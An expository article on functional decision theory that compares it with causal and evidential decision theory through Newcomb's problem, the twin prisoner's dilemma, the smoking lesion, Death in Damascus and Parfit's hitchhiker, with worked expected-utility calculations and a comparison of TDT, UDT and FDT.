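# Functional decision theory and acting as though one's choice sets the policy of similar agents

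## Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the two older theories

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice which holds that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever someone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a replacement for causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two theories that philosophers had argued over since the 1970s. Yudkowsky and Soares both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The three theories agree on most everyday choices, but they differ when another party's behaviour matches the agent's own without the agent causing the match.

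Yudkowsky and Soares open with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory. In the dilemma, two people each gain by betraying the other, but both lose if both do it. In this version, an agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and each knows that the other reasons exactly as she does and will reach the same conclusion. The payoffs are in dollars, which stand for whatever the agent values.

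| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

Whether her twin cooperates or defects, the agent gets $1,000 more by defecting. Her choice has no causal effect on the twin's, so defecting seems better. But her twin is reasoning the same way, and if that reasoning leads to defection, both will defect and get $1,000 each, when each could have had a million. To decide whether to cooperate, the agent must first decide whether her choice counts as settling her twin's. Causal and evidential theorists answer differently, and their disagreement is over one term in a formula they otherwise share.

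### Expected utility and two readings of "if"

Decision theorists rank acts by expected utility. An act's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable that outcome is if one performs the act. Let S range over the possible states of the world, exactly one of which is the actual one, and let U measure how good an outcome is. Then, for an act A:

EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

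The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of misused dominance reasoning. One act dominates another if it is better in some states of the world and worse in none. A student reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass the exam, and also if he is going to fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Suppose that passing is worth 100 units of utility to him, that the effort of studying lowers his utility by 10, and that studying raises his chance of passing from 40% to 80%. Studying then has an expected utility of 70, and not studying has one of 40. Dominance is a safe guide only when the choice makes no difference to which state is the actual one, and the two theories disagree about what "makes no difference" means.

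The evidential reading takes "P(S if A)" to be an ordinary conditional probability, the probability one would give to S on learning that one had done A:

EDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

The best act is then the one the agent would most like to learn they had done. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built the decision theory of *The Logic of Decision* (1965) on this formula. It gives the right answer in the student's case, since studying is both a cause of passing and a sign of it. The theory runs into trouble because one event can be a sign of another without causing it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads again, though the first toss has no effect on the second.

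The causal reading goes back to a letter of May 1972 to the philosopher David Lewis. Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, S would be the case", which the formula abbreviates as A > S:

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(A > S) × U(A and S)

If A has no influence on S, the probability of this conditional is the probability of S, no matter how strong a sign of S the act is. The best act is the one that would cause the best expected results, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Stalnaker wrote that if an act is merely a sign of something good, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" for doing it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal and published it in 1978. Brian Skyrms and Lewis later wrote versions that put the causal facts into the description of the states, and all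 these versions agree in ordinary cases. Yudkowsky and Soares use a more recent notation, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" operator, which sets the act directly, updates everything the act causally affects and leaves everything else unchanged.

### Newcomb's problem

Stalnaker wrote that letter because he had just come across a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast her choice and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would one-box. The predictor has now left, and the agent knows all of this. Nozick asked his readers only to have enormous confidence in the predictor, while Yudkowsky and Soares put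 its accuracy at 99%.

An evidential theorist calculates expected value using probabilities conditional on her choice. The opaque box has a 99% chance of being full if she takes only that box and a 1% chance if she takes both.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly print $999,000 for the first of these figures, but give $990,000 when they work the same odds for FDT.) Because the opaque box may hold so much money, the evidential theorist prefers one box even if the predictor is barely better than chance. If its accuracy is q whichever way she chooses, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when q × $1,000,000 exceeds (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which means q must be above 0.5005.

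A causal theorist starts from the fact that the opaque box is already full or empty. Her choice cannot change the probability p that it is full, so she uses the same p to calculate the expected payoff of taking one box and of taking both.

- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for any value of p, and the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect that difference. Under the new formula, dominance and expected utility agree in this problem, where they had seemed to Nozick to conflict. Stalnaker counted that agreement as a merit of the formula.

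Someone who accepts the dominance argument in Newcomb's problem fully believes that she will leave with only $1,000, and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Nozick made this point in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 column in *Scientific American*, in reply to the many readers who had written in thinking that two-boxers hope to outwit the predictor. Stalnaker noted that, having taken both boxes, she would be rational to bet that the million is not there. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), traced the disagreement to two kinds of conditional sentence. One-boxers are moved by "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire", and two-boxers by "if I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand". A person can accept both sentences as true, so arguing over the facts of the case will not bring the two sides together.

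People disagree about Newcomb's problem. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both, while most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent. Professional philosophers slightly favour taking both. The Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports a 2020 survey in which 39.0% of them chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

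### Lewis's argument that the two puzzles are one

Predictors this accurate are rare, but Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that Newcomb's problem still matters, because the prisoner's dilemma has the same structure and is common in real life.

He starts by redescribing the dilemma with boxes. Each prisoner has a transparent box containing $1,000, and defecting means taking the money. Each also receives a million dollars if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand, so the payoffs are exactly those in the table above. Nothing a prisoner does now affects whether they get their own million. The chooser in Newcomb's problem is in the same position, except that her million depends on a prediction that she will leave her thousand, not on what another prisoner does.

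Lewis then removes that difference in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction, either. A machine could run a process whose result would justify a prediction, and pay out or not according to that result. The obvious process is simulation, in which a replica of the agent is put in a replica of her predicament to see whether it takes its thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. But the most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner.

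If the agent is 99% confident that her twin will choose as she does, EDT gives $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, the same figures as in Newcomb's problem. On CDT, defecting is again better by $1,000. A stranger is a much worse replica than a twin, but Lewis thought that even a poor replica might be enough, since the probability of a matching choice only has to exceed 0.5005. Below that level, the prisoner should defect on either theory, so the puzzle disappears.

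All this requires people to be consistent, but it doesn't favour either theory. Someone who cooperates with a twin because the twin thinks alike should also take one box, and someone who takes both boxes should also defect. Lewis took both boxes. He held that a prisoner should defect however alike the two are and however certain they are of deciding alike, because neither prisoner's choice affects whether the other betrays him. The philosopher John Leslie thought that Lewis had failed to feel the force of his own argument. Leslie (1991) imagined a perfect double in another half of the universe, who is bound to throw a stone if he throws one. He called his influence on the distant stone "quasi-causing" and granted that it is not true causation, but held that it is just as good for guaranteeing that things get done. Leslie and Lewis disagree about whether ensuring something without causing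 it gives a person a reason to act, though they need not disagree about what happens in such a case.

### The smoking lesion

EDT would win this argument if only matching behaviour mattered, but the standard reply points to cases in which an act is correlated with a bad outcome and yet avoiding the act seems silly. In an early example from Nozick, a man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines people towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to professional baseball, but he chooses baseball because that choice would indicate that he probably lacks the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice of career cannot change which man was his father.

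The version that became standard, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Skyrms, concerns smoking. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion causes people to love smoking, and it also gives them cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion. In the simplest model, everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does. EDT then assigns $990,000 to refraining and $11,000 to smoking, so the evidential theorist refrains. The causal theorist smokes, because her choice cannot change whether she has the lesion. Refraining is the kind of conduct that Lewis had in mind in *Causal decision theory* (1981) when he accused the non-causal theory of an irrational policy of managing the news.

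Evidential theorists can reply with the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed. Someone with the lesion will feel a craving for cigarettes. Once the agent has noticed whether she has the craving, she already has all the evidence about the lesion that her behaviour could supply. She learns nothing more by smoking, so EDT allows her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point and also call the lesion problem "badly confused". In a population that followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. The problem needs an agent who is ignorant of her own desires and who lives, without knowing it, among people who decide differently from her. Because the problem is weak evidence against EDT, they advise philosophers to drop it, and they base their own case against EDT on other problems.

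The smoking lesion also mattered historically because it has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. In both, something beyond the agent's influence has determined whether she gets the million, and she then chooses whether to take a sure $1,000. Gibbard and Harper concluded that a rational agent must treat the two alike. She can take both boxes and smoke, as CDT requires, or take one box and refrain, as EDT does. The tickle defence does not separate the two problems, because the version of EDT that smokes also takes both boxes. Yet many people want to take one box and smoke, and Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an agent who did so would on average gain the most across the two problems. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), his first attempt at a third theory, Yudkowsky already aimed to get one-boxing in Newcomb's problem together with the causal answer in a puzzle of the lesion type.

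Anyone who wants to take one box in Newcomb's problem and also to smoke in the smoking lesion problem needs a reason to treat the two differently. Nozick had warned that a parallel case cannot settle a decision by itself, since whatever makes one case clear and the other hard may also be a reason to decide them differently. Yudkowsky found a candidate for such a difference by imagining that a causal theorist could bind herself in advance. Before the predictor has made a forecast, she would gladly make a binding promise to take one box, since the promise would cause the million to be there. She would turn down a binding promise not to smoke, since it would do nothing for her health. So the two problems differ even by her own standards. She can accept this and still take both boxes once the predictor has gone, and some defenders of CDT hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to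 one-box even though one-boxing itself is irrational. But the thought experiment gave those who wanted both answers something definite to look for. They needed a connection between a choice and the rest of the world that is wider than causation and narrower than correlation, so that it links the agent to her twin and to the predictor but does not link the smoker to her lesion.

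## The functional view: choosing the output that all copies of a decision procedure share

Yudkowsky and Soares found such a connection in the agent's own reasoning. They describe her deliberation as carrying out a decision function, a mathematical rule that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Her twin in the next room follows the same rule, and a good predictor has worked out what the rule returns. So when the agent considers defecting, she should imagine the rule returning "defect" in both rooms, rather than imagining that she defects while her twin's choice stays the same.

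Under functional decision theory, as under CDT, an agent should look for the best effects. But she should count those effects "across all instances" of her decision algorithm, as MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) puts it.

In the twin dilemma, a functional agent considers what would happen under each conclusion her current reasoning could reach. If she concludes that she should cooperate, her twin cooperates too and she gets $1,000,000. If she concludes that she should defect, they both defect and she gets $1,000. She therefore cooperates, and she need not care about her twin or believe that her twin is kind. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), the theory's main statement in a philosophy journal, has agents compare the possible outputs of their decision function. But FDT still recommends an act, not a sort of agent to be, and the agent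 considers the algorithm only to work out what would accompany each act.

### What two calculators share

Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the world are both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be nearly certain that the other does too, even if the machines have quite different designs. Neither machine affects the other, and they agree because they are working out the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, which holds between two systems whose behaviour depends on the same function.

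Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators can give matching answers without a common cause. Any two calculators on Earth share some history, but the same match would occur if they were on different sides of the universe, built by humans and by aliens who had discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky had earlier given a more exact argument, with one calculator in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both multiplying 678 by 987. An observer knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and gives each a probability of 50%. She has also inspected the complete physical state of both machines, so learning more about the factory that made them would tell her nothing. In a standard causal diagram, the two displays should now be independent, with a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. Yet she should expect the displays to match. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node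 to the diagram for the abstract result of the multiplication, with arrows running from it to both displays. The node represents the observer's uncertainty about arithmetic, so someone who could do every calculation instantly would not need it.

Subjunctive dependence includes causal dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever her calculator displays, she would have written something different had the display been different, so her writing depends on the sum as well as on the machine. A coincidental match does not amount to subjunctive dependence. Suppose the scribe's calculator is pink and, by chance, so is one in Tokyo. No function links the two colours, so if she had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

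A predictor can depend on an agent's decision function without running a copy of it. Yudkowsky gives the example of the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw that the answer was 5050 without adding them one by one. A predictor may likewise reach the agent's conclusion by a shorter route. She may also make mistakes, which weaken the link between her forecast and the agent's choice but do not remove it.

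A predictor's accuracy alone does not create the link. Levinstein and Soares describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. The forecast does not depend on the agent's reasoning, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. But they also write that a reliable predictor's forecast depends on the agent's algorithm whatever method the predictor uses, even if he just looks the agent up in an appointment book. The two passages are consistent only if "reliable" means more than being right most of the time, presumably that the forecast would also have been right if the agent had decided otherwise. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that functional theorists need a general account of when a prediction depends on an algorithm.

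### Intervening on the function instead of the act

FDT and CDT differ in one term. With Pearl's "do" operator, and in the notation used above for expected utility, Levinstein and Soares's two formulas are:

CDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(act = A)) × U(A and S)

FDT: EU(A) = Σ P(S | do(FDT(P, G) = A)) × U(A and S)

P stands for the agent's probabilities, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. FDT(P, G) is the output of the agent's decision function when it works from P and G. Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action."

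The graphs for Newcomb's problem illustrate this. A causal theorist draws one arrow from the agent's predisposition to her act and another from her predisposition to the prediction, which determines what is in the opaque box. To evaluate one-boxing, he sets the act to "one box" and follows the arrows out of it, which lead only to the payoff. The prediction doesn't change because it is on a separate branch. A functional theorist puts the output of the decision function at the top of the graph, with arrows to both the act and the prediction. She sets that output, rather than the act, to "one box", which changes both the act and the prediction, and therefore what is in the box.

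This graph looks circular because the decision function takes the agent's model of the world as an input, and that model contains a variable for the function's output on that same model. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that this does no harm, because the agent needs only a name for the output to include the variable, not its value, just as a student can write "let x be the answer" before solving for x. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a data structure can contain an accurate description of itself, by the technique that programmers use to write programs that print their own code. The agent can therefore refer to "the output of this procedure on this model", work out what would accompany each possible value, and return the best one, which makes it the variable's actual value.

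The formula takes the graph as given. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no comparable method for the non-causal arrows that FDT also needs. They also lack a theory of counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible, such as "if this function gave a different output". In simple problems, people mostly agree on where the arrows go. When everything that correlates with an act is also an effect of it, as with the student deciding whether to study, all three theories give the same answer.

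### The three standard cases

In the twin dilemma, both players cooperate if the agent sets the shared function's output to "cooperate", and both defect if she sets it to "defect". She therefore compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. She ignores the outcomes in which the twins choose differently, which would pay her $1,001,000 or nothing, because she never imagines one function giving two outputs for the same input. If the twins match only 99% of the time, she gives those outcomes a weight of 1%. The expected value is then $990,000 for cooperating and $11,000 for defecting, the same as under EDT.

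**Newcomb's problem.** If the agent sets the output to "one box", she takes one box, and the probability that the opaque box is full becomes 99%. If she sets it to "two boxes", she takes both, and the probability becomes 1%. One-boxing is therefore worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. These figures match EDT's, but the agent reached them by intervening on something the prediction depends on rather than by treating her act as evidence.

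An obvious objection is that, once she has worked this out, she is almost sure that she will take one box and therefore 99% sure that the million is there, so she should take the extra $1,000 as well. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that, to consider taking both boxes, she has to imagine her function returning "two boxes", and the predictor would very probably have foreseen that. The causal theorist's dominance argument holds the prediction fixed while the act changes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare holding it fixed to imagining that a sound calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. A causal theorist will not accept the comparison, since he thinks the prediction, unlike the sum, is a past event that the agent should treat as fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that every way of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so an appeal to dominance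 cannot decide between them.

Yudkowsky has a further argument against the causal theorist's graph. Suppose a causal theorist called Bob has watched a thousand games in which the predictor was always right. When he sees the next player take one box, he confidently expects it to contain a million dollars. On his own turn, he deletes from his graph the connection he used to make that prediction. A timeless decision theorist, as Yudkowsky called followers of his 2010 theory, uses the same graph for herself as for everyone else. Bob can reply that choosing calls for a different kind of supposition from predicting other players, but he needs to defend that difference.

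**The smoking lesion.** EDT and CDT each treat this problem exactly as they treat Newcomb's, but FDT does not, because the lesion does not result from a prediction of what the agent will do. No arrow runs from her decision function to the lesion or to the cancer.

To work the case out in full, Yudkowsky and Soares have to specify how the lesion affects her choice. They suppose that it changes her goals, so that she values smoking at $1,000 if she has the lesion and slightly dislikes smoking if she doesn't. She cannot tell which goals she has. The lesion thus determines which inputs her decision function receives. For an agent who has the lesion, let p be the probability she assigns to having it, and q the probability that she would smoke if she lacked it. Survival is worth $1,000,000, so a 1% chance of survival is worth $10,000 and a 99% chance is worth $990,000. The calculation values smoking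 at $1,000 throughout because it uses her actual goals.

- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The value of p is the same in both lines because the output of her function does not affect whether she has the lesion. The lines differ only in the p × $1,000 that smoking adds, so she smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares want to retire the problem partly because it is strange to have an agent calculate with goals she does not know she has. Yudkowsky's 2010 version is easier to follow. A gene makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and more likely to chew gum, but chewing gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who do not. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Yudkowsky supposes that the gene determines which of two decision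 procedures a person carries out. It cannot change what either procedure returns, just as it cannot change the answer to a sum. Someone who imagines her procedure returning "avoid gum" must therefore imagine everyone who shares that procedure avoiding gum, including everyone else with the gene. Avoiding gum would then no longer be a sign of lacking the gene, and more of these people would die, so she chews gum. On this account, the evidential theorist mistakenly imagines changing her own choice while people who reason just as she does go on choosing as before.

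### No influence on the past

When functional decision theorists "set" the output of a function, they change a variable in a model that they use to compare options. The actual function has one output, which was the same when the predictor examined the agent. The agent in Newcomb's problem accepts that her decision sends no physical signal back to the earlier forecast, and the agent in the twin dilemma accepts that she does not cause her twin to do anything.

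Yudkowsky's diagrams include an arrow from the abstract product of 678 and 987 to a calculator's display. He means only that our uncertainty about computations follows the same rules as our uncertainty about causes, and he cautions against reading the arrow as a claim that a number acted on the machine. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise take no position on whether functions exist as objects in their own right.

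Levinstein and Soares write, more boldly, that the agent has "control" over the algorithm her twin implements, because it is the same algorithm as hers. Their formula requires only the weaker claim that the twin's act varies with the agent's in the hypotheticals she compares, though "control" could suggest some power over a person in another room. Yudkowsky has a causal theorist propose a test in which a force unknown to the predictor presses the one-box button for a confirmed two-boxer, who then gets an empty box. A functional theorist can agree with that result, since the force has bypassed the reasoning that the predictor modelled. The theorists disagree about whether an agent making a decision should picture her choice as that kind of interruption or as the conclusion of her reasoning.

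### Meeting Death in Damascus

Philosophers' intuitions about Newcomb's problem are so divided that Levinstein and Soares do not treat it as decisive. They argue for FDT from cases they think have clearer answers, several of which adapt an old story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory. Death meets a woman in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. He predicted yesterday which city she would be in, and he is never wrong. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. If she and Death are in different cities, she survives, which is worth $1,000 to her.

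CDT's advice to her changes with what she expects to do. If she is confident that she will stay, she expects Death to be in Damascus, so fleeing looks better. Once she is confident that she will flee, staying looks better. The philosopher James Joyce has proposed that she keep revising her beliefs until the two options look equally good, which happens when she gives herself a 50.05% chance of staying. CDT then permits either option, so she may pay a dollar to die in Aleppo. The functional agent stays, because she finds that she dies at no cost if her output is "stay" and dies a dollar poorer if it is "flee".

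In a variant due to the philosopher Arif Ahmed, travel is free, and for $1 the woman can buy a truly random coin to decide where she goes. Death cannot predict how it will land. The functional agent buys the coin because it gives her an even chance of survival, worth $499 after the coin's price, while either city is worth nothing without it. The causal theorist whom Joyce describes doesn't buy it, even though he knows he will certainly die without it. He reasons that Death's location is fixed whatever he does, so at least one of the two cities offers him a 50% chance or better, worth at least $500, and the coin would waste a dollar.

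Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of CDT might recommend buying the coin. Their third case is meant to count against all the standard versions. In it, the agent can also climb Mount Olympus, at a cost of $1,001. If she dies there, she gets to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501 to her. The table gives her payoffs in dollars.

| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
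|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent in Aleppo** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Agent in Damascus** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Agent on Olympus** | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Olympus is worse than either city in every column, so CDT rules it out. But Death will be wherever she is, so only the payoffs on the diagonal are possible. FDT therefore recommends Olympus, for a payoff of $500.

These cases support FDT over CDT but not over EDT, which also recommends buying the coin and climbing Olympus. Levinstein and Soares argue against EDT with a blackmail case in which paying is evidence of a better outcome but does nothing to bring it about.

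They also discuss a case, which Joyce had examined at length, that seems to count against FDT. A woman can shoot a despot. Killing him is worth 10 units of utility to her, missing is worth -30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerves but makes the hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit. In a group of 100 people, then, 16 shoot and miss while 8 shoot and hit, so shooting is a sign of a shaky hand.

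Levinstein and Soares argue that the lesion cannot alter the decision function, because a function with fixed inputs has a fixed output. A graph of the problem should therefore have no arrow from the lesion to the function, and the lesion must affect behaviour in some other way. In their model, it influences whether a person is hard-wired to shoot or to hold fire, and the hard-wiring overrides FDT with some probability y. FDT's recommendation matters only in the remaining cases, where the chance of having the lesion is still 20%. Shooting then has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, or 2 − 2y allowing for the override, so FDT recommends shooting.

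Levinstein and Soares admit that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who do not, but they attribute this to factors outside the theory's control. They add that other ways of filling in the story give different problems with different correct answers. That is reasonable, but it means that the answer depends heavily on how one draws the graph. The same is true of the philosopher Andy Egan's case, in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths and is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares suppose that being a psychopath consists in what one would do, and so depends on one's decision function. Their agent does not press the button. They acknowledge that one could instead model psychopathy like the lesion, as something that bypasses reasoning. An agent who thought psychopaths were rare might then press it. The formula is the same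 in both models, but the answers differ because the models make different assumptions about what depends on a decision.

### How TDT, UDT and FDT differ

FDT is the latest of three closely related theories. In all three, the agent considers the output of a computation instead of a physical movement. The theories differ in how they treat observations, and in whether the agent chooses one act at a time or a complete policy, which assigns an act to every observation she might make.

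Yudkowsky wrote up timeless decision theory (TDT) in 2010. A TDT agent's causal diagram includes a node for the output of the abstract computation she is carrying out. She works out how good the world would be for each value of that node and returns the best value. As in the usual order of deliberation, she updates her beliefs on what she has seen before she compares acts.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) came out a year before that write-up. The computer engineer Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) because there seemed little hope that Yudkowsky would publish his own theory soon. Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI that knows its own program, S. It receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The universe is itself a program that runs S somewhere inside it, and the AI may be unsure which program the universe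 is. To evaluate Y, it works out what would follow logically if S returned Y on input X. What follows includes the behaviour of any other program that is logically equivalent to S, even if someone wrote it quite differently. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule exactly:

UDT1: EU(Y, given X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a complete history of how the possible universe-programs might run, and U(E) is its value. M is the probability that the AI's "mathematical intuition" assigns to that history if S were to return Y on input X. Dai does not specify how such an intuition would work, much as FDT does not specify where its graph comes from.

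The formula has no step in which the AI discards possibilities that its input has ruled out. Dai illustrates this with a problem called counterfactual mugging. An AI has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the AI for the $100. On tails, it gives the AI $10,000 if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this, as a TDT agent does, sees a choice between having $100 and having nothing, so it refuses. Dai's AI pays because it still counts both sides of the coin. If the predictions are accurate, paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, whereas refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

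Dai later revised the theory so that the AI chooses a whole policy f, a mapping from inputs to outputs:

UDT1.1: EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

The AI finds the best mapping before it looks at its input, then does what the mapping assigns to that input. This helps when copies of an agent have to act differently. Suppose two copies receive the labels 1 and 2 and win a prize only if one goes left and the other goes right. A copy that considers only the best output for label 1 has no firm reason to prefer left or right. If both copies search through whole policies in the same way, they settle on the same one, such as "left for 1, right for 2", and win. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* now defines UDT as choosing the policy, or mapping from observations to actions, that is best according to the agent's initial beliefs.

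Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 version of FDT returns to graphs like those of TDT but treats observations more as UDT does. Their causal formula conditions on an observation x alongside "do(act = A)", whereas their functional formula includes x only as an input to the function, in "do(FDT(P, G, x) = A)". A new observation therefore changes which output the agent considers varying, but does not rule out the worlds in which she would have seen something else. The published formula selects a single act, though Yudkowsky and Soares say in their notes that they prefer a version that selects policies. As far as they can tell, the difference matters only in some problems with several agents. Levinstein and Soares also give the single-act formula and treat observations as inputs.

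| Theory | What the agent imagines varying | What an observation does | What she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her physical act | Changes her probabilities | An act |
| TDT (2010) | The output of the computation she carries out | Changes her probabilities | An act |
| UDT1 (2009) | Her program's output on the input received | Picks out the input, with no updating | An act |
| UDT1.1 (2010) | Her program's whole mapping from inputs to outputs | Picks out the act that the chosen policy assigns | A policy |
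| FDT (2017 and 2020) | Her decision function's output on the inputs received | Picks out which output to vary | An act, or a policy in the version its authors prefer |

In Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, all the theories in the table except CDT agree, because the agent chooses without first seeing any evidence of what the other party did. These theories can disagree once she has seen something that depended on a prediction of her choice, such as the contents of two transparent boxes or a blackmailer's letter.

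## The functional view on promises and threats: acting as one would have committed to act

A functional agent's choice is more surprising when she has already seen what the other party did. She still does what she would have committed to do beforehand, given the chance, even if doing it now costs her money and brings her nothing.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to pay him $1,000 from a cash machine there. He cannot make her pay once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she is lying. Being left to die would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. The case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, and the figures come from Yudkowsky and Soares.

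Once in the city, a causal theorist would not pay, because paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. An evidential theorist would not pay either, because she already knows she is safe and learning that she had paid would be bad news. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there.

A functional agent considers what her decision function should return when she is safe in the city. The driver is predicting that output, so it affects whether she gets there at all. Her expected losses are:

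- Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

She therefore pays. The driver doesn't have to be an expert. If he is equally good at spotting payers and refusers, paying is the better policy as long as he is right more than about 50.03% of the time. The LessWrong wiki's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* makes the same point about a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces.

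The philosopher David Gauthier had already defended keeping one's word in such cases. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) adapts David Hume's story of two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Each does better if they harvest together. The first farmer needs help now and can offer only his own help later. But he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, and he is indifferent to his neighbour, so he would lose nothing by breaking his word. He is also a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If he believes that he will have most reason not to help when the time comes, he cannot sincerely say that he will, and he ends up harvesting alone.

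Gauthier concludes that the farmer should compare whole courses of action. The farmer cannot choose to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because to give it sincerely he must intend to keep it. His best available course is to give the assurance and keep it, and this is his reason to help his neighbour later. An objector might say that this reason is weaker a fortnight after the farmer gives his word. Gauthier answers that the farmer can foresee this change, so he could not give his word sincerely now.

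Gauthier's argument depends on what a person can sincerely intend, whereas FDT's depends on what someone else predicts. A hitchhiker who follows FDT would pay even if she had promised nothing, as long as the driver picked her up because he expected her to pay.

### Two transparent boxes

Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, but fewer would leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem, which Gary Drescher described in his 2006 book *Good and Real*. In this version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The first holds $1,000, and the predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second if and only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full.

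Under CDT and EDT, she takes both boxes, since $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Under FDT, she leaves the $1,000. Her decision function has two possible inputs, "full" and "empty", and she is choosing its output for "full". Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if the second were empty. If her output for "full" is "one box", the predictor foresees this 99% of the time and she gets $1,000,000. The other 1% of the time, she finds the second box empty and gets $1,000 with probability q. If her output for "full" is "two boxes", she finds the second box empty 99% of the time and again gets $1,000 with probability q. The other 1% of the time, she gets $1,001,000.

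- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

One-boxing is better whatever the value of q. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".) An agent who finds the second box empty has no reason to leave the $1,000, so q should be 1. The expected totals are then $990,010 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

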